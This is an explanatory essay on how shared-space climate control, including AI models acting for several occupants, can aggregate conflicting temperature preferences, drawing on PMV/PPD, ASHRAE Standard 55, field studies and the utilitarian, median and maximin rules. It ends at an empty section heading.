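# How AI that controls a shared space should balance many occupants against a minority

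## Why one setting cannot suit everyone in a room

Most heating, cooling and lighting systems serve a whole room at once, so its occupants share a temperature, and often a light level, even when they want different ones. A facilities manager may choose the setting, or the colleague who sits nearest the thermostat, or software that collects the occupants' wishes. Building engineers have studied this choice for decades, mainly for temperature in offices, and researchers have proposed explicit rules for it. One rule minimises the group's total discomfort, another protects the person who fares worst, and a third lets anyone block a setting they cannot bear. The rules differ most in how they treat an occupant whose wishes are unlike everyone else's. AI assistants that take requests from several people at once now have to make a similar choice.

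### Zones and setpoints

Engineers divide a large building into thermal zones, each with its own heating and cooling unit. A zone may be a single open-plan office or several rooms that share a thermostat. The control system tries to hold the whole zone at one temperature, called the setpoint. When the air at the sensor drifts from the setpoint, the unit sends warmer or cooler air to the entire zone until the reading returns. A draught or a sunny window can make one desk slightly warmer or cooler than the next, but the system cannot deliberately give two people in the same zone different temperatures.

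People in the same room want different temperatures, partly because a body that produces more heat, or loses less of it through clothing, needs cooler air. Engineers measure the insulation of clothing in clo, with typical winter office wear at about 1.0 and summer wear at about 0.5. The American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE, 2022) estimates that each extra 0.1 clo lowers the comfortable temperature by roughly 0.8 °C. On that estimate, two colleagues whose outfits differ by 0.5 clo could want temperatures 4 °C apart. Activity matters even more. According to TU Delft's *Thermal Comfort*, a university course reader, a seated person in office clothing is comfortable at about 23 °C, while someone in the same clothes who is moving around and doing physical work needs only 15 °C. Age, illness, habit and the climate a person is used to may also change the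 temperature they find comfortable.

Jung and Jazizadeh, in *Comparative assessment of HVAC control strategies*, conclude that some discomfort is inevitable when several people share one heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) unit, unless their preferences are close. The usual practice is to plan for a typical occupant. ASHRAE's definition of a thermal zone refers to its "representative occupant(s)", and a manager setting the thermostat works out what temperature such a person would find neutral.

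### Fanger's predicted vote

The standard tool for that calculation is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published in 1970. It estimates the average answer a large group would give when asked how warm or cold they feel on a seven-point scale with neutral at zero. Someone who feels slightly warm votes +1, someone warm +2 and someone hot +3. The cool side mirrors this, with −1 for slightly cool, −2 for cool and −3 for cold. Fanger collected answers on this scale from 1,396 people, most of them of college age, in climate chambers. He also calculated how far each set of conditions would push a body out of heat balance, and fitted an equation relating the two. PMV uses four inputs that describe the room (air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity) and two that describe the people (clothing and activity).

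An average hides the spread around it, so Fanger added a second index, the predicted percentage dissatisfied, or PPD:

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

Here "dissatisfied" means a vote of +2 or beyond on the warm side, or −2 or beyond on the cool side. When the predicted mean vote is 0, the exponential equals 1 and the formula gives 100 − 95 = 5, so one person in twenty is dissatisfied even at the best setting. The figure rises to about 10% at a mean vote of ±0.5, 26% at ±1 and 77% at ±2. The 5% includes both people who feel too cold and people who feel too warm. Dissatisfaction is lowest at zero, so a manager who warms the room from there to help the cold occupants makes more people too warm than the change relieves.

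Both indices are still used, and the current international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), includes a computer program for calculating them. The 5% minimum comes from laboratory research, and more people are dissatisfied in occupied buildings. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) checked the model against a global database of field studies. Across some 57,000 records, the PMV matched the person's reported sensation only 34% of the time, and it was off by about one point on the scale on average. When the model predicted a neutral sensation, about 25% of people called the temperature unacceptable.

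Some of that gap reflects poor inputs, since field researchers often have to estimate clothing and activity. The PPD curve itself held up fairly well near the middle of the scale. When Cheung and colleagues used the sensations people reported instead of the ones the model predicted, the share who objected was close to Fanger's figures between −1 and +1. The least reliable step is predicting how a particular person will feel from the state of the room, which a controller needs to do.

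*Thermovote* (Erickson and Cerpa, 2012) describes how the managers of a university building chose their winter setpoints. They assumed fixed values for clothing, activity, humidity and air speed, then solved for the air temperature at which the predicted mean vote would be zero (neutral). This gave 23.3 °C for rooms with little sun and 22.2 °C for sunnier ones. During a baseline week, the 39 people who worked in the zones under study logged how they felt. The model's estimate stayed close to neutral for most of the week, but most of the occupants reported feeling cool or cold, which a manager relying only on the calculation would have missed. This is thin evidence, because it covers one week in one building and the heating did not always reach its setpoint.

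### The 80% target

ASHRAE's *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023), known as Standard 55, aims to specify conditions that will be satisfactory "for a majority of the occupants" rather than all of them. It defines a satisfactory environment as one that suits a "substantial majority (more than 80%)". The standard prescribes no setpoint, because clothing and activity vary too much from place to place. Under the standard, designers should instead keep the predicted mean vote between −0.5 and +0.5.

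By Fanger's formula, those limits should leave only about 10% dissatisfied. The other 10% allows for local discomfort, such as a draught on the neck or a cold floor, which the whole-body calculation leaves out. ASHRAE now also supports the limits with field studies, in which roughly 80% of occupants found such conditions satisfactory. The remaining 20% is close to the 25% who objected at predicted neutrality in the global database. In real buildings, a well-chosen single temperature seems to leave about a fifth to a quarter of people dissatisfied, rather than a twentieth.

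Few office buildings keep even 80% of their occupants satisfied with the temperature. Huizenga, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2006), in *Air quality and thermal comfort in office buildings*, analysed survey answers from 34,169 occupants of 215 office buildings, nine in ten of them in the United States and the rest in Canada and Finland. Occupants rated their satisfaction with the temperature from −3 to +3. Only 11% of the buildings satisfied at least 80% of their respondents, even counting a neutral vote of 0 as satisfied. On average, 59% of a building's respondents were satisfied.

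How bad the picture looks depends on which answers qualify. Karmann, Schiavon and Arens (2018), in *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied*, repeated the exercise with 351 buildings and 52,980 occupants from the same long-running survey, so the two samples probably overlap. They counted in three ways:

| Votes counted as satisfied | Buildings reaching 80% |
|---|---|
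| −1 (slightly dissatisfied) and above | 33% |
| 0 (neutral) and above | 8% |
| +1 (slightly satisfied) and above | 2% |

The 2017 edition of Standard 55 allowed the first count, but ASHRAE's 2022 amendment moved to the last and strictest one. The survey may, however, understate how well buildings meet the 80% target. It asked about temperature in general, so a worker who remembers one freezing February may mark down a room that is fine on most days. The target applies to a building's design and to how people feel at a given moment, and Karmann and colleagues point out that the standard sets no threshold for long-term satisfaction.

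Among the dissatisfied occupants in the 215 buildings surveyed, 5,546 said that in warm weather their workspace was often too hot, and 5,450 said it was often too cold, so overheating alone does not explain the complaints. These totals pool many buildings, so they do not prove that people who felt hot and people who felt cold shared a room. Huizenga and colleagues read them partly as a sign of wasteful overcooling. But the most common complaints suggest that sharing was at least part of the problem: people said that their area was hotter or colder than others, that they had no access to the thermostat, and that other people adjusted it. Among the one in ten who had their own thermostat, 76% were satisfied, compared with 56% of the rest, and the difference persisted after the researchers controlled for office type and gender.

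### The decision problem

Better sensors and models would help a controller learn what each person wants, but they would not settle what to do when those preferences conflict. That problem has a simple formal statement.

Suppose n people share a zone and must all have the same setting, x. Person i's discomfort at that setting is dᵢ(x), which is lowest at the person's ideal and grows as x moves away from it. An aggregation rule turns everyone's preferences, given by these n discomfort functions, into a single choice of x.

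Any rule that turns n people's discomfort curves into one setting depends on a judgment about whose discomfort counts and how much, and temperature readings cannot supply that judgment. A manager who sets the room by predicted mean vote avoids the question, in a sense, by replacing the n real people with one imaginary average person. The 80% target also avoids it, because it limits how many people may be unhappy but not how unhappy they are or which people they are.

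Over time, it matters a great deal whether the same people are always dissatisfied. If the same fifth of an office is too cold every day, the percentage satisfied is the same as if a different fifth were too cold each day, but one group bears all the discomfort instead of everyone sharing it. That group is a persistent minority, meaning its preference loses in almost every decision. Temperature is especially likely to create persistent minorities because the things that determine a person's ideal temperature, such as age, illness or the kind of work they do, change slowly or not at all. The standards acknowledge such people but don't specify how much weight to give them. Standard 55 covers healthy adults. ISO refers designers to a separate document for people with special requirements, such as a physical disability. ASHRAE accepts that some rooms cannot satisfy all their occupants and requires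 the designer to identify any known group that will not be satisfied.

The same problem arises wherever an AI system acts for several people and must make one choice for all of them. An assistant that runs a family home has one thermostat but several principals, the people whose wishes it exists to serve. In an office it may control the lights or blinds for a whole floor, and for a meeting it may have to pick one time, one running order or one version of the minutes. In each case the assistant needs an aggregation rule, a way to turn several people's preferences into one decision. If its developers have not chosen one, its behaviour will still amount to one, such as obeying whoever spoke last.

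### Five people in one office

A single example will serve to compare the rules. Five people work in an office that forms one thermal zone. Four of them are happiest at 22 °C and the fifth at 26 °C. Each person's discomfort is the distance in degrees between the setting and their ideal, so that

dᵢ(x) = |x − pᵢ|

where pᵢ is the ideal temperature of person i. At 25 °C, for instance, the fifth worker has a discomfort of 1 and each of the others a discomfort of 3. Everyone tolerates 1.5 °C either way. The tolerance range, meaning the temperatures that a person finds acceptable, is therefore 20.5 to 23.5 °C for each of the four and 24.5 to 27.5 °C for the fifth. The ranges do not meet, so every possible setting is unacceptable to somebody.

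A gap of 4 °C between colleagues' ideal temperatures is wide but plausible, since a difference of half a clo in clothing can produce it. The example assumes that all five workers have already dressed as they reasonably can and still have these ideal temperatures, so asking the fifth to put on a jumper would not resolve the conflict. It also assumes that a degree away from the ideal is equally unpleasant for everyone, and equally unpleasant whether the room is too warm or too cool, although real people differ in both respects.

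In a room of five people, four satisfied occupants make up exactly 80%. That meets the target in ASHRAE's *Standard 55-2020*, a short fact sheet that gives the figure as 80%. The formal definition requires more than 80%, so all five people must be satisfied to meet it.

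## What a comfort vote or a complaint tells the controller

In the example office, every worker's ideal temperature and tolerance range are given. A real controller must estimate them from thermometer readings and whatever the occupants choose to report.

Those reports can carry different information. An ideal temperature is a single number, while a tolerance range is a band, and two people with the same ideal can have bands of very different widths. Sensitivity is how fast a person's comfort falls as the room moves away from their ideal, and it need not be the same in both directions. Jung and Jazizadeh describe people who object quickly when a room warms up but tolerate a good deal of cold, and others who do the reverse. A complaint shows only that someone was uncomfortable enough at one moment to speak up. If the fifth worker complains at 22 °C, the manager learns that 22 °C is too cold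 for that person, but not whether 23 °C would be warm enough or whether their ideal is as high as 26 °C.

### From votes to a comfort profile

With enough votes from one person, researchers can estimate that person's ideal temperature, tolerance and sensitivity together. They draw a comfort profile, a curve showing how likely the person is to be comfortable at each temperature. The curve shows probabilities because the same person may call 23 °C comfortable on Monday and too warm on Thursday.

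For some of their profiles, Jung and Jazizadeh had real votes in which people marked, from −50 to +50, how much cooler or warmer they wanted the room. They counted anything from −5 to +5 as "comfortable". A stronger wish for warmth became "uncomfortably cool", and a stronger wish for cooling "uncomfortably warm". They then fitted three curves to each person's votes. A bell curve covers the temperatures at which the person voted comfortable. Half a bell curve covers the "too cool" votes that overlap with that span, and is highest at the coldest temperature the person ever called comfortable. Another half covers the "too warm" votes and is highest at the warm end. Comfort at a temperature t is the comfortable curve's share of the total height:

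comfort(t) = C(t) / [K(t) + C(t) + W(t)]

Here C, K and W are the heights of the comfortable, too-cool and too-warm curves. If they are 0.20, 0.05 and 0 at some temperature, the score is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. The three curves count equally, however many votes each is based on, because many "too cool" votes may only mean that the room was often cold. Finally, Jung and Jazizadeh rescale each person's score curve so that its lowest point becomes 0% and its highest 100%.

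The peak of the curve is the person's ideal temperature. The tolerance range is every temperature that scores above a chosen cut-off, such as 80%. Sensitivity is the slope, which Jung and Jazizadeh measure as the change in comfort between one available setting and the next. In their example, one person has a 48% chance of being comfortable at 21.0 °C and a 72% chance at 21.5 °C, so moving up half a degree gains that person 24 percentage points. Another has a 50% chance at 21.0 °C and a 40% chance at 21.5 °C, so moving down gains that person 10 points. Jung and Jazizadeh would give priority to the first person when choosing between these two settings. In their simulations, taking sensitivity into account usually changed the setpoint.

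A profile needs a lot of votes. Each synthetic profile used 50 votes drawn for a simulated person, in line with the real datasets. Volunteers in a short study may supply that many, but ordinary occupants rarely will.

### Why silence is hard to read

Complaints are easier to collect, because occupants report them unprompted. In *Statistical Analysis of Unsolicited Thermal Sensation Complaints in Commercial Buildings*, Federspiel (1998) analysed complaint logs covering 690 buildings and about 23,500 occupants. One log, from a site on the Texas coast where some 7,500 people worked, had 2,405 entries over twelve months, of which 1,373 were "too hot" and 950 "too cold". The average hot complaint came at 26.6 °C and the average cold one at 18.7 °C, and the two groups barely overlapped. Federspiel calculated that keeping the buildings between 70 and 75 °F (21.1 to 23.9 °C) would have prevented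 about 96.5% of the complaints, and concluded that most complaints come from faults and poor control rather than from differences in what people prefer.

That is good evidence about complaints but much weaker evidence about discomfort. The Texas log has roughly one hot or cold complaint a year for every three workers. In the office surveys by Huizenga and colleagues, about four in ten people in an average building were not satisfied with the temperature. The buildings and the questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many dissatisfied people never complain. Federspiel notes that it is reasonable to assume a person who complains is dissatisfied, but not that a dissatisfied person will complain. The fifth worker, who sits at 22 °C and wants 26 °C, is in the middle of the band where the log has few entries, so a manager could take that worker's silence as agreement with the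 other four.

Complaint logs suit a building operator's purposes better than an occupant's. The model in *Predicting the frequency of hot and cold complaints in buildings* weighs the energy saved by uncomfortable conditions against the cost of the service calls they cause. Wang, Federspiel and Arens (2005), in *Correlation between temperature satisfaction and unsolicited complaint rates*, compared complaint rates with satisfaction ratings to support a method of putting a price on discomfort. This is sensible accounting for a maintenance department, but a controller that minimises the cost of complaints takes no account of occupants who are uncomfortable and don't complain.

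### The TherMOOstat programme

In September 2014, the University of California, Davis, launched TherMOOstat to make reporting easier. The existing channel was a work order, which most students could not submit online. In TherMOOstat, students and staff enter their building and room and choose "Hot", "Warm", "Perfect", "Chilly" or "Cold". Pritoni, Salmon and colleagues (2017) report in *Occupant thermal feedback for improved efficiency in university buildings* that about 4,300 people used it in 2015 and cast just under 10,000 votes, covering 152 of the 498 buildings on its list. At that rate, a little over two votes per person per year, it would take more than twenty years to collect 50 votes from one user.

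Over the first 16 months, 34% of votes were "Cold", 21% "Chilly", 18% "Perfect", 10% "Warm" and 17% "Hot". These shares don't show how many people on campus were comfortable, because people voted mainly when they were uncomfortable. When Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues (2017) surveyed users for *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing*, 98% said they voted when uncomfortable, 16% when bored and 13% when comfortable. Only 46 people completed the survey, and the researchers deliberately recruited more of the frequent voters, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large gap between voting when uncomfortable and voting when comfortable.

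Participation also fell. TherMOOstat received about 900 votes a month at first, then fewer over time, with a partial recovery after the university added a mobile app. It collected 12,000 votes over 23 months, spread across more than 100 buildings. Some users had given up or were about to: "If the situation doesn't change I'll stop using the service," one wrote. But Sanguinetti and colleagues point out that voting may also have declined because rooms improved and people had less to report, or because the novelty wore off. Vote counts alone don't show which of these happened. The researchers found this a serious obstacle to automatic control, since software that receives no votes from a room cannot distinguish an empty room from a comfortable one, or from one full of people who don't use the tool.

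Which occupants vote depends partly on how the votes are collected. Staff made up 4% of users of the version on the university's web portal but 42% of app users. A controller trained on the portal votes would have learned mostly about students, who move between classrooms, and little about the people who sit in one office all day.

People who cast opposite votes may not have different preferences. In one case, the TherMOOstat team received warm votes from one room and cold votes from the room next door. They found a closed vent in the warm room that was forcing extra air into neighbouring rooms, and adjusting the vents solved the problem. A controller that chose a temperature between the two votes would have been wrong, because nobody needed to compromise. In another case, different people in a single zone kept sending opposite votes, and the staff could only explain to each of them that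 others felt differently and suggest ways to adapt.

### Who ends up in the minority

On the Davis campus, cold votes made up a larger share of votes in warmer quarters of the year, which suggests that the university was overcooling its buildings. Surveys of American offices also suggest overcooling, and most of the people affected are women. Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021), in *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 office buildings. They found that 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, and nearly two-thirds of those were women. The odds of dissatisfaction were 1.8 times as high for women as for men. Men accounted for only 24% of the reports of being too cold in summer. Most dissatisfied people gave the same answer for summer and winter, so much of the discomfort fell on the same people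 all year.

Researchers disagree about why women are colder. The predicted mean vote depends on an estimate of how much heat a person's body produces. *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand* (Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt, 2015) argued that the standard values come from an average man and may overstate women's metabolic rate by up to 35%. If so, the calculation would predict that many women feel warmer than they do, and a manager who relied on it would set the room too cool for them.

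REHVA, a European federation of heating and ventilation associations, objected in a published reply that the two researchers measured 16 women and no men, and that the standards rest on laboratory experiments with equal numbers of each sex. When everyone sat still in the same light clothing, men preferred 25.4 °C and women 25.8 °C in one set of experiments, and 25.0 °C and 25.1 °C in another. REHVA agrees that women produce somewhat less heat, but says they also lose less through the skin. It attributes most of the difference in real offices to clothing, because women dress for the summer while some men still wear suits.

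The same reply cites a review of earlier research in which women were about 1.7 times as likely as men to express dissatisfaction, and more sensitive to departures from their ideal temperature, especially when it was too cool. These findings are compatible with the laboratory results. A controller that stored only ideal temperatures would treat a man and a woman with the same ideal identically, even though one might be more uncomfortable than the other when the room is warmer or cooler than that.

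Parkinson and colleagues object to explanations based on metabolism or clothing because these treat women, rather than the air conditioning, as the source of the problem. They think the main cause is that offices are too cold. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from questionnaires and Twitter posts rather than thermometers in the offices. If overcooling is to blame, a higher summer setpoint would help many people with little discomfort for the rest. If the cause is a difference in bodies or sensitivity, some conflict will remain after engineers fix the building. Both explanations are probably partly true.

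Sex is a poor guide to what temperature a particular person wants. Kingma later told National Geographic that men's and women's ideal temperatures overlap greatly, and that clothing and activity explain more of the difference than metabolism does. *Implications of lower indoor temperatures* describes a comparison of cold-sensitive and cold-resilient people of both sexes. The cold-sensitive group's resting metabolic rate was 18% lower after adjustment for clothing, while men's and women's neutral temperatures differed by only 0.9 °C. A small study in *PNAS*, quoted by Gizmodo, also attributes individual differences mainly to physical traits such as body size and composition.

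Older people tend to want more warmth, though the evidence is patchier. Makhmalbaf, Khodahemmati and Shahandashti (2026) surveyed 366 university occupants and found that older adults had less than half the odds of reporting that they felt too warm, and men had more than three times the odds that women did. *Designing for mild winters* found that in Hong Kong's parks in winter, people under 60 felt neither warm nor cool at an air temperature of about 19.1 °C, those aged 60 to 75 at 20.7 °C and those over 75 at 22.1 °C. The Hong Kong figures are outdoor measurements with wide margins of error, so they support the direction of the difference more than its size.

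There is less evidence on illness. *Association of thermal perceptions, metabolic rate, clothing, and local skin temperature* covers office workers with a "cold constitution", a lasting tendency to feel cold rather than a diagnosed disease. In summer air conditioning, 29 such workers felt significantly colder than 60 others, but the two groups' comfort votes did not differ significantly. A controller that relied only on comfort votes might have missed that these workers felt colder.

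Thermostat settings at home may also be biased evidence of what occupants want. In the households studied in *Thermostat wars?*, women felt thermal discomfort more often than men, while men were more likely to say that a negotiation had ended in agreement or compromise. This may be because the other person more often gives in to the man. If so, a smart thermostat that learns from the final setting would record the result of an uneven negotiation as the household's preference.

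### Whether one person's "cold" equals another's

Weighing one occupant's votes against another's is harder than collecting honest votes from everyone, because the controller has to treat the same answer as meaning roughly the same thing from each person.

*Challenging the assumptions for thermal sensation scales* (Schweiker, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016) tested part of this assumption by asking 33 people to mark where "cold", "cool", "slightly cool" and the other standard labels belonged on a ten-centimetre line. Most did not space the labels evenly, and participants differed widely over which stretch of the line was comfortable. The paper also cites earlier work in which the share of people classed as comfortable ranged from 21% to 70% under comparable conditions, depending on the scale. *Evaluating assumptions of scales for subjective assessment of thermal environments* (Arsano and Reinhart,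 2020) reports on a much larger international study, with 8,225 questionnaires from 26 countries. Only some of the responses fitted the usual assumptions, and people's reading of the scales varied with climate, season and language. In Japanese and Korean, for example, the usual words for "warm" describe a pleasant feeling (*How humans adapt to hot climates*), so a vote of "warm" may not be a request for cooling.

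People can also agree about a sensation but disagree about whether it is acceptable. In *Perception of cold hands*, women and men gave the same ratings at the same skin temperature, but half of the men and none of the women accepted a "very cold" sensation in their hands.

How much this matters depends on the aggregation rule. The two people in Jung and Jazizadeh's example make a convenient test. Call them A and B, and suppose the room must be at either 21.0 °C or 21.5 °C:

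| Setting | A's comfort | B's comfort | Total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.0 °C | 48% | 50% | 98 | 48 |
| 21.5 °C | 72% | 40% | 112 | 40 |

The utilitarian rule, which maximises total comfort, picks 21.5 °C. The maximin rule, which does the best it can for whoever is worst off, picks 21.0 °C. Both treat A's and B's percentages as being on the same scale, since the first rule adds them and the second compares them.

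Suppose B scores too harshly, and a fair reading would add 10 points to both of B's scores. The utilitarian choice stays at 21.5 °C, because B still loses 10 points from the warmer setting and A still gains 24. The maximin choice switches to 21.5 °C, where the lower score is now B's 50, compared with A's 48 at 21.0 °C. Suppose instead that B's scores need no correction, but each point matters more to B than to A. Once it matters more than 2.4 times as much, B's loss outweighs A's gain and the utilitarian choice switches to 21.0 °C. The controller therefore has to compare gains and losses between people to apply the utilitarian rule, and to identify who is worse off at a given setting to apply the maximin rule.

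Other rules need less information. If A and B vote for "warmer" or "cooler", the controller doesn't have to compare their discomfort, but it gives a mild preference the same weight as real misery. A veto rule lets anyone exclude a setting they find unacceptable, so the controller needs only each person's own limits. This still gives more influence to people who set narrow limits, even when nobody is exaggerating on purpose.

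Jung and Jazizadeh stretch every profile to run from 0% to 100%, which assumes that the difference between their best and worst temperatures matters equally to everyone. This has some appeal as a form of equal treatment, but it can distort comparisons between people. Suppose two people's unstretched curves both reach a minimum of zero, but one peaks at 70% and the other at 95%. Stretching turns a 7-point drop into 10 points for the first person and about 7.4 for the second, though their votes don't show that the first person minds more. It also gives the same 0% to someone whom the cold makes ill and someone who merely dislikes it.

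Large differences in discomfort can still be compared. Few people would doubt that a colleague shivering in a coat is worse off than one who would like the room a degree cooler, and clothing or skin temperature can support that judgment. Small differences are harder to compare. In a survey of thousands, differences in how individuals use the scale may partly cancel out, but in a room of five, one unusually stoical person can change the result.

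## Minimising total discomfort: averages, medians and majorities

One way to settle the conflict in the example office is to add up everyone's discomfort and choose the temperature at which the sum is smallest. This is the utilitarian rule. If dᵢ(x) is again person i's discomfort at setting x, the controller picks the x that minimises

D(x) = d₁(x) + d₂(x) + … + dₙ(x)

Adding up everyone's discomfort treats a given amount of it as equally bad whoever feels it. This does not settle how to measure discomfort, and different measures can lead to quite different temperature settings for the same five people.

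### How the measure of discomfort changes the answer

In the example, discomfort is the distance in degrees from a person's ideal temperature. At 22 °C four workers have none and the fifth is 4 degrees off, so the total is 4. Warming the room by one degree reduces the fifth worker's discomfort by one but adds one for each of the other four, so the total rises by three. Cooling it makes all five worse off, so the total is lowest at 22 °C. In any group, warming the room lowers the total as long as more than half the people are too cold, so the total is smallest at the median, the ideal temperature of the person in the middle. It doesn't matter how far the minority's ideal is from the median. If the fifth worker wanted 30 °C, the best setting would still be 22 °C.

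However, people may mind the fourth degree away from their ideal more than the first. Suppose discomfort grows with the square of the distance, so that being 2 degrees off is four times as bad as being 1 degree off. Total discomfort is then lowest at the mean of the ideals, (4 × 22 + 26) / 5 = 22.8 °C. At that temperature, the fifth worker is 3.2 degrees off and the other four are 0.8 degrees off each, which also adds up to 3.2. Because a small change in temperature affects people in proportion to how far off they already are, a little more warmth would add about as much discomfort for the four together as it removed for the fifth.

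A majority vote also selects 22 °C, because four of the five occupants prefer it to any other temperature. More generally, if everyone has one ideal temperature and likes the room less the further it is from that ideal, the median ideal of an odd-sized group beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. The median is also harder than the mean to manipulate with false votes.

A controller could instead maximise the number of people who are satisfied. Any setting from 20.5 to 23.5 °C satisfies four of the five workers, so all settings in that range score equally. Choosing 23.5 °C would still satisfy those four, and the fifth worker would be 2.5 degrees too cold instead of 4 degrees too cold at 22 °C.

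With only two people, minimising the sum of distances often doesn't identify a single best temperature. If one wants 22 °C and the other 26 °C, the total is 4 degrees at every temperature between them, because each degree closer to one preference is a degree further from the other. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give 24 °C. A controller that adds distances needs another rule to break the tie, and that rule determines who is comfortable.

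### When one person outweighs four

So far every degree has counted the same for everyone. Now suppose the fifth worker is five times as sensitive as the others, perhaps because of a circulatory illness, so each degree away from 26 °C counts as 5. The table shows the totals under the three measures.

| Setting | Summed distances | Summed squares | Summed distances, fifth worker five times as sensitive |
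|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | **4** | 16 | 20 |
| 22.8 °C | 6.4 | **12.8** | 19.2 |
| 24 °C | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 26 °C | 16 | 64 | **16** |

In the last column the best setting is 26 °C, which is ideal for one person and 4 degrees too warm for the other four. The break-even point is a factor of four, where all settings from 22 to 26 °C have the same total, so a small change in the estimate could move the room by 4 degrees. With summed squares, the best setting changes more gradually, from 24 °C at a factor of four to about 24.2 °C at a factor of five.

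Unlike majority rule, the utilitarian rule can therefore favour a minority with much more at stake, though it sides with the majority when people's stakes are similar. Whether the minority wins depends on the estimate of sensitivity, which requires many votes from each person and a comparison between people. Most systems tried in real buildings don't attempt this estimate.

### Thermovote

Erickson and Cerpa built Thermovote because the predicted mean vote depends on inputs that are hard to measure, and asking the occupants is more direct. The 39 participants worked in five zones of an administrative office and two zones of a graduate lab, and voted by phone or website on the standard seven-point scale. Every ten minutes the software averaged the latest vote from each person. It then used Fanger's equation to calculate how much warmer or cooler the air had to be for the average to reach neutral,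 and moved the setpoint by that amount unless the room was still adjusting to an earlier change. If people's votes are proportional to how far the temperature is from their ideal, the room settles at the mean of their ideal temperatures, which would be about 22.8 °C in the example office.

The average covered everyone who had voted at least once that day. If one of them was silent during a ten-minute period, the software entered a neutral vote for them. Erickson and Cerpa reasoned that people seldom report being comfortable but are eager to report discomfort. Most silent people probably were comfortable. But the software would also count a cold person who gave up voting in the morning as content for the rest of the day, and it left out anyone who never voted.

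The researchers ran the fixed setpoints for a week, then a schedule learned from that week's votes, then three weeks of real-time voting. In one lab they continued real-time voting for five months. The figures below come from the paper's tables.

| | Office, fixed setpoint | Office, real-time votes | Lab, fixed setpoint | Lab, real-time votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied or somewhat satisfied | 25% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
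| Felt neutral | 0% | 67% | 0% | 38% |
| Felt cool or cold | 58% | 0% | 46% | 30% |

The learned schedule came in between, with 67% of the office satisfied or somewhat satisfied. It made one zone too warm, probably because the weather had changed since the week the researchers collected the votes.

The paper's text and table give different figures for the lab. In the text, 53% of people were comfortable and 12% felt cool or cold, while the table gives 38% and 30%. For the office, the table lists 77% as "somewhat satisfied" and 23% as "satisfied", and the text has these the other way round. The lab discrepancy matters more for judging how the rule treats a minority. If the table is right, almost a third of people in the lab still felt cool or cold after five months of voting, though only 7% said they were somewhat dissatisfied. The software stored votes without identifiers to protect privacy,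 so there is no way to tell from its records whether the same people felt cool or cold every day.

Energy use during one week of real-time voting was 10.1% lower than on similar past days. The office zones became 1.2 °C warmer on average and the lab zones 1.8 °C cooler. Erickson and Cerpa suggest that neighbouring rooms then differed less in temperature and lost less heat to one another. One winter week is limited evidence for a general claim about savings.

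Erickson and Cerpa also suspected that some people exaggerated. In one office zone during the baseline week, most people voted "cold" but many voted "hot". The researchers guessed that a minority who did not want more heat voted "hot" to offset the majority. This can work when seven-point votes are averaged, since one +3 cancels three votes of −1. The evidence is weak, though, because votes that week were only logged and did not affect the temperature. The researchers considered offering only "hot", "neutral" and "cold". That would have changed the rule as well as the form, because an average of three-point votes mostly counts how many people are on each side and so leads towards the median. They worried that they would then be unable to tell whether the majority was slightly warm or hot.

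### Majority votes, summed gaps and requests

In *Field experiments on energy consumption and thermal comfort in the office environment*, Murakami, Terano and colleagues (2007) let about 50 people in an open-plan office send requests from their own computers during the cooling season. According to Jung and Jazizadeh, the system moved the setpoint in whichever direction the majority wanted at that moment. It used 20% less energy than a constant 26 °C, with about the same share of people satisfied. The saving cannot be credited to the voting alone, because the system's "Logic for Building a Consensus" also weighed energy use, and the operator could adjust the balance. *A Study on Control Method of Air Conditioning System* (Murakami, Harada and colleagues, 2008) proposed adding a "Women priority control logic", which would have ended the equal weighting of requests.

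Jazizadeh and colleagues tested the summed-distance rule by putting a temperature sensor in every room of a thermal zone and adjusting the shared thermostat to minimise the sum of the gaps between each room's temperature and its occupants' preferred temperatures. According to Jung and Jazizadeh's summary of the trial, average daily airflow fell by 39% and comfort improved. They treat the fall in airflow as an energy saving, although airflow accounts for only part of an HVAC system's energy use. A later study by members of the same group optimised for comfort and energy together. Energy use fell by 18.8% and 32.3% in two zones but rose by 7.3% in another because of its occupants' preferences.

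Comfy, a commercial app, answers requests one at a time. *Control for the People*, by Baker and Hoyt, describes its use at 16 sites in the United States and India. Someone who presses "Warm My Space" or "Cool My Space" gets a ten-minute stream of warm or cool air, and the software also uses the requests to adjust the thermostat's range for that time of day. If another person in the same space makes the opposite request, the current stream stops, so in the short run the outcome depends on who pressed a button last.

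On average, users asked for warmth at 21.8 °C and for cooling at 23.3 °C, but the ranges overlapped. A tenth of users typically asked for cooling when the thermostat read below 20.6 °C, and almost a tenth typically asked for warmth when it read above 23.3 °C. Sunshine or a badly placed thermostat probably explains some of these requests. Baker and Hoyt, who worked for the company that makes Comfy, call conflicting requests uncommon. They report no measurements of satisfaction or energy use, so their paper is evidence that people keep using such an app but provides little evidence about whether the app treats them well.

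In the summer of 2019, Azbil, a Japanese maker of building controls, worked with Keio University on a trial that compared people who voted on the temperature with people who didn't, on an office floor with 298 workers. Each "cold" vote raised a zone's setpoint by 0.5 °C and each "hot" vote lowered it by 0.5 °C. Energy use fell by 3%. Satisfaction, counting neutral answers, rose by 4.5 percentage points among people who had voted and by 14.0 points among those who hadn't. Azbil suggests that some workers were uncomfortable but didn't bother to vote, and benefited from the votes of others. If so, silent occupants don't necessarily lose under a voting rule, provided that someone with similar wishes votes, but a person whose wishes are unlike everyone else's can't rely on other people's votes. The comparison is based on 87 questionnaires and about a week of voting.

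These trials compared a fixed setpoint with control based on occupants' votes or preferences, but they did not compare aggregation rules with each other. They are reasonable evidence that responding to occupants works better than ignoring them. They are much weaker evidence that averaging works better than majority voting, or that either works better than a rule that protects the minority.

### Simulating three rules on the same people

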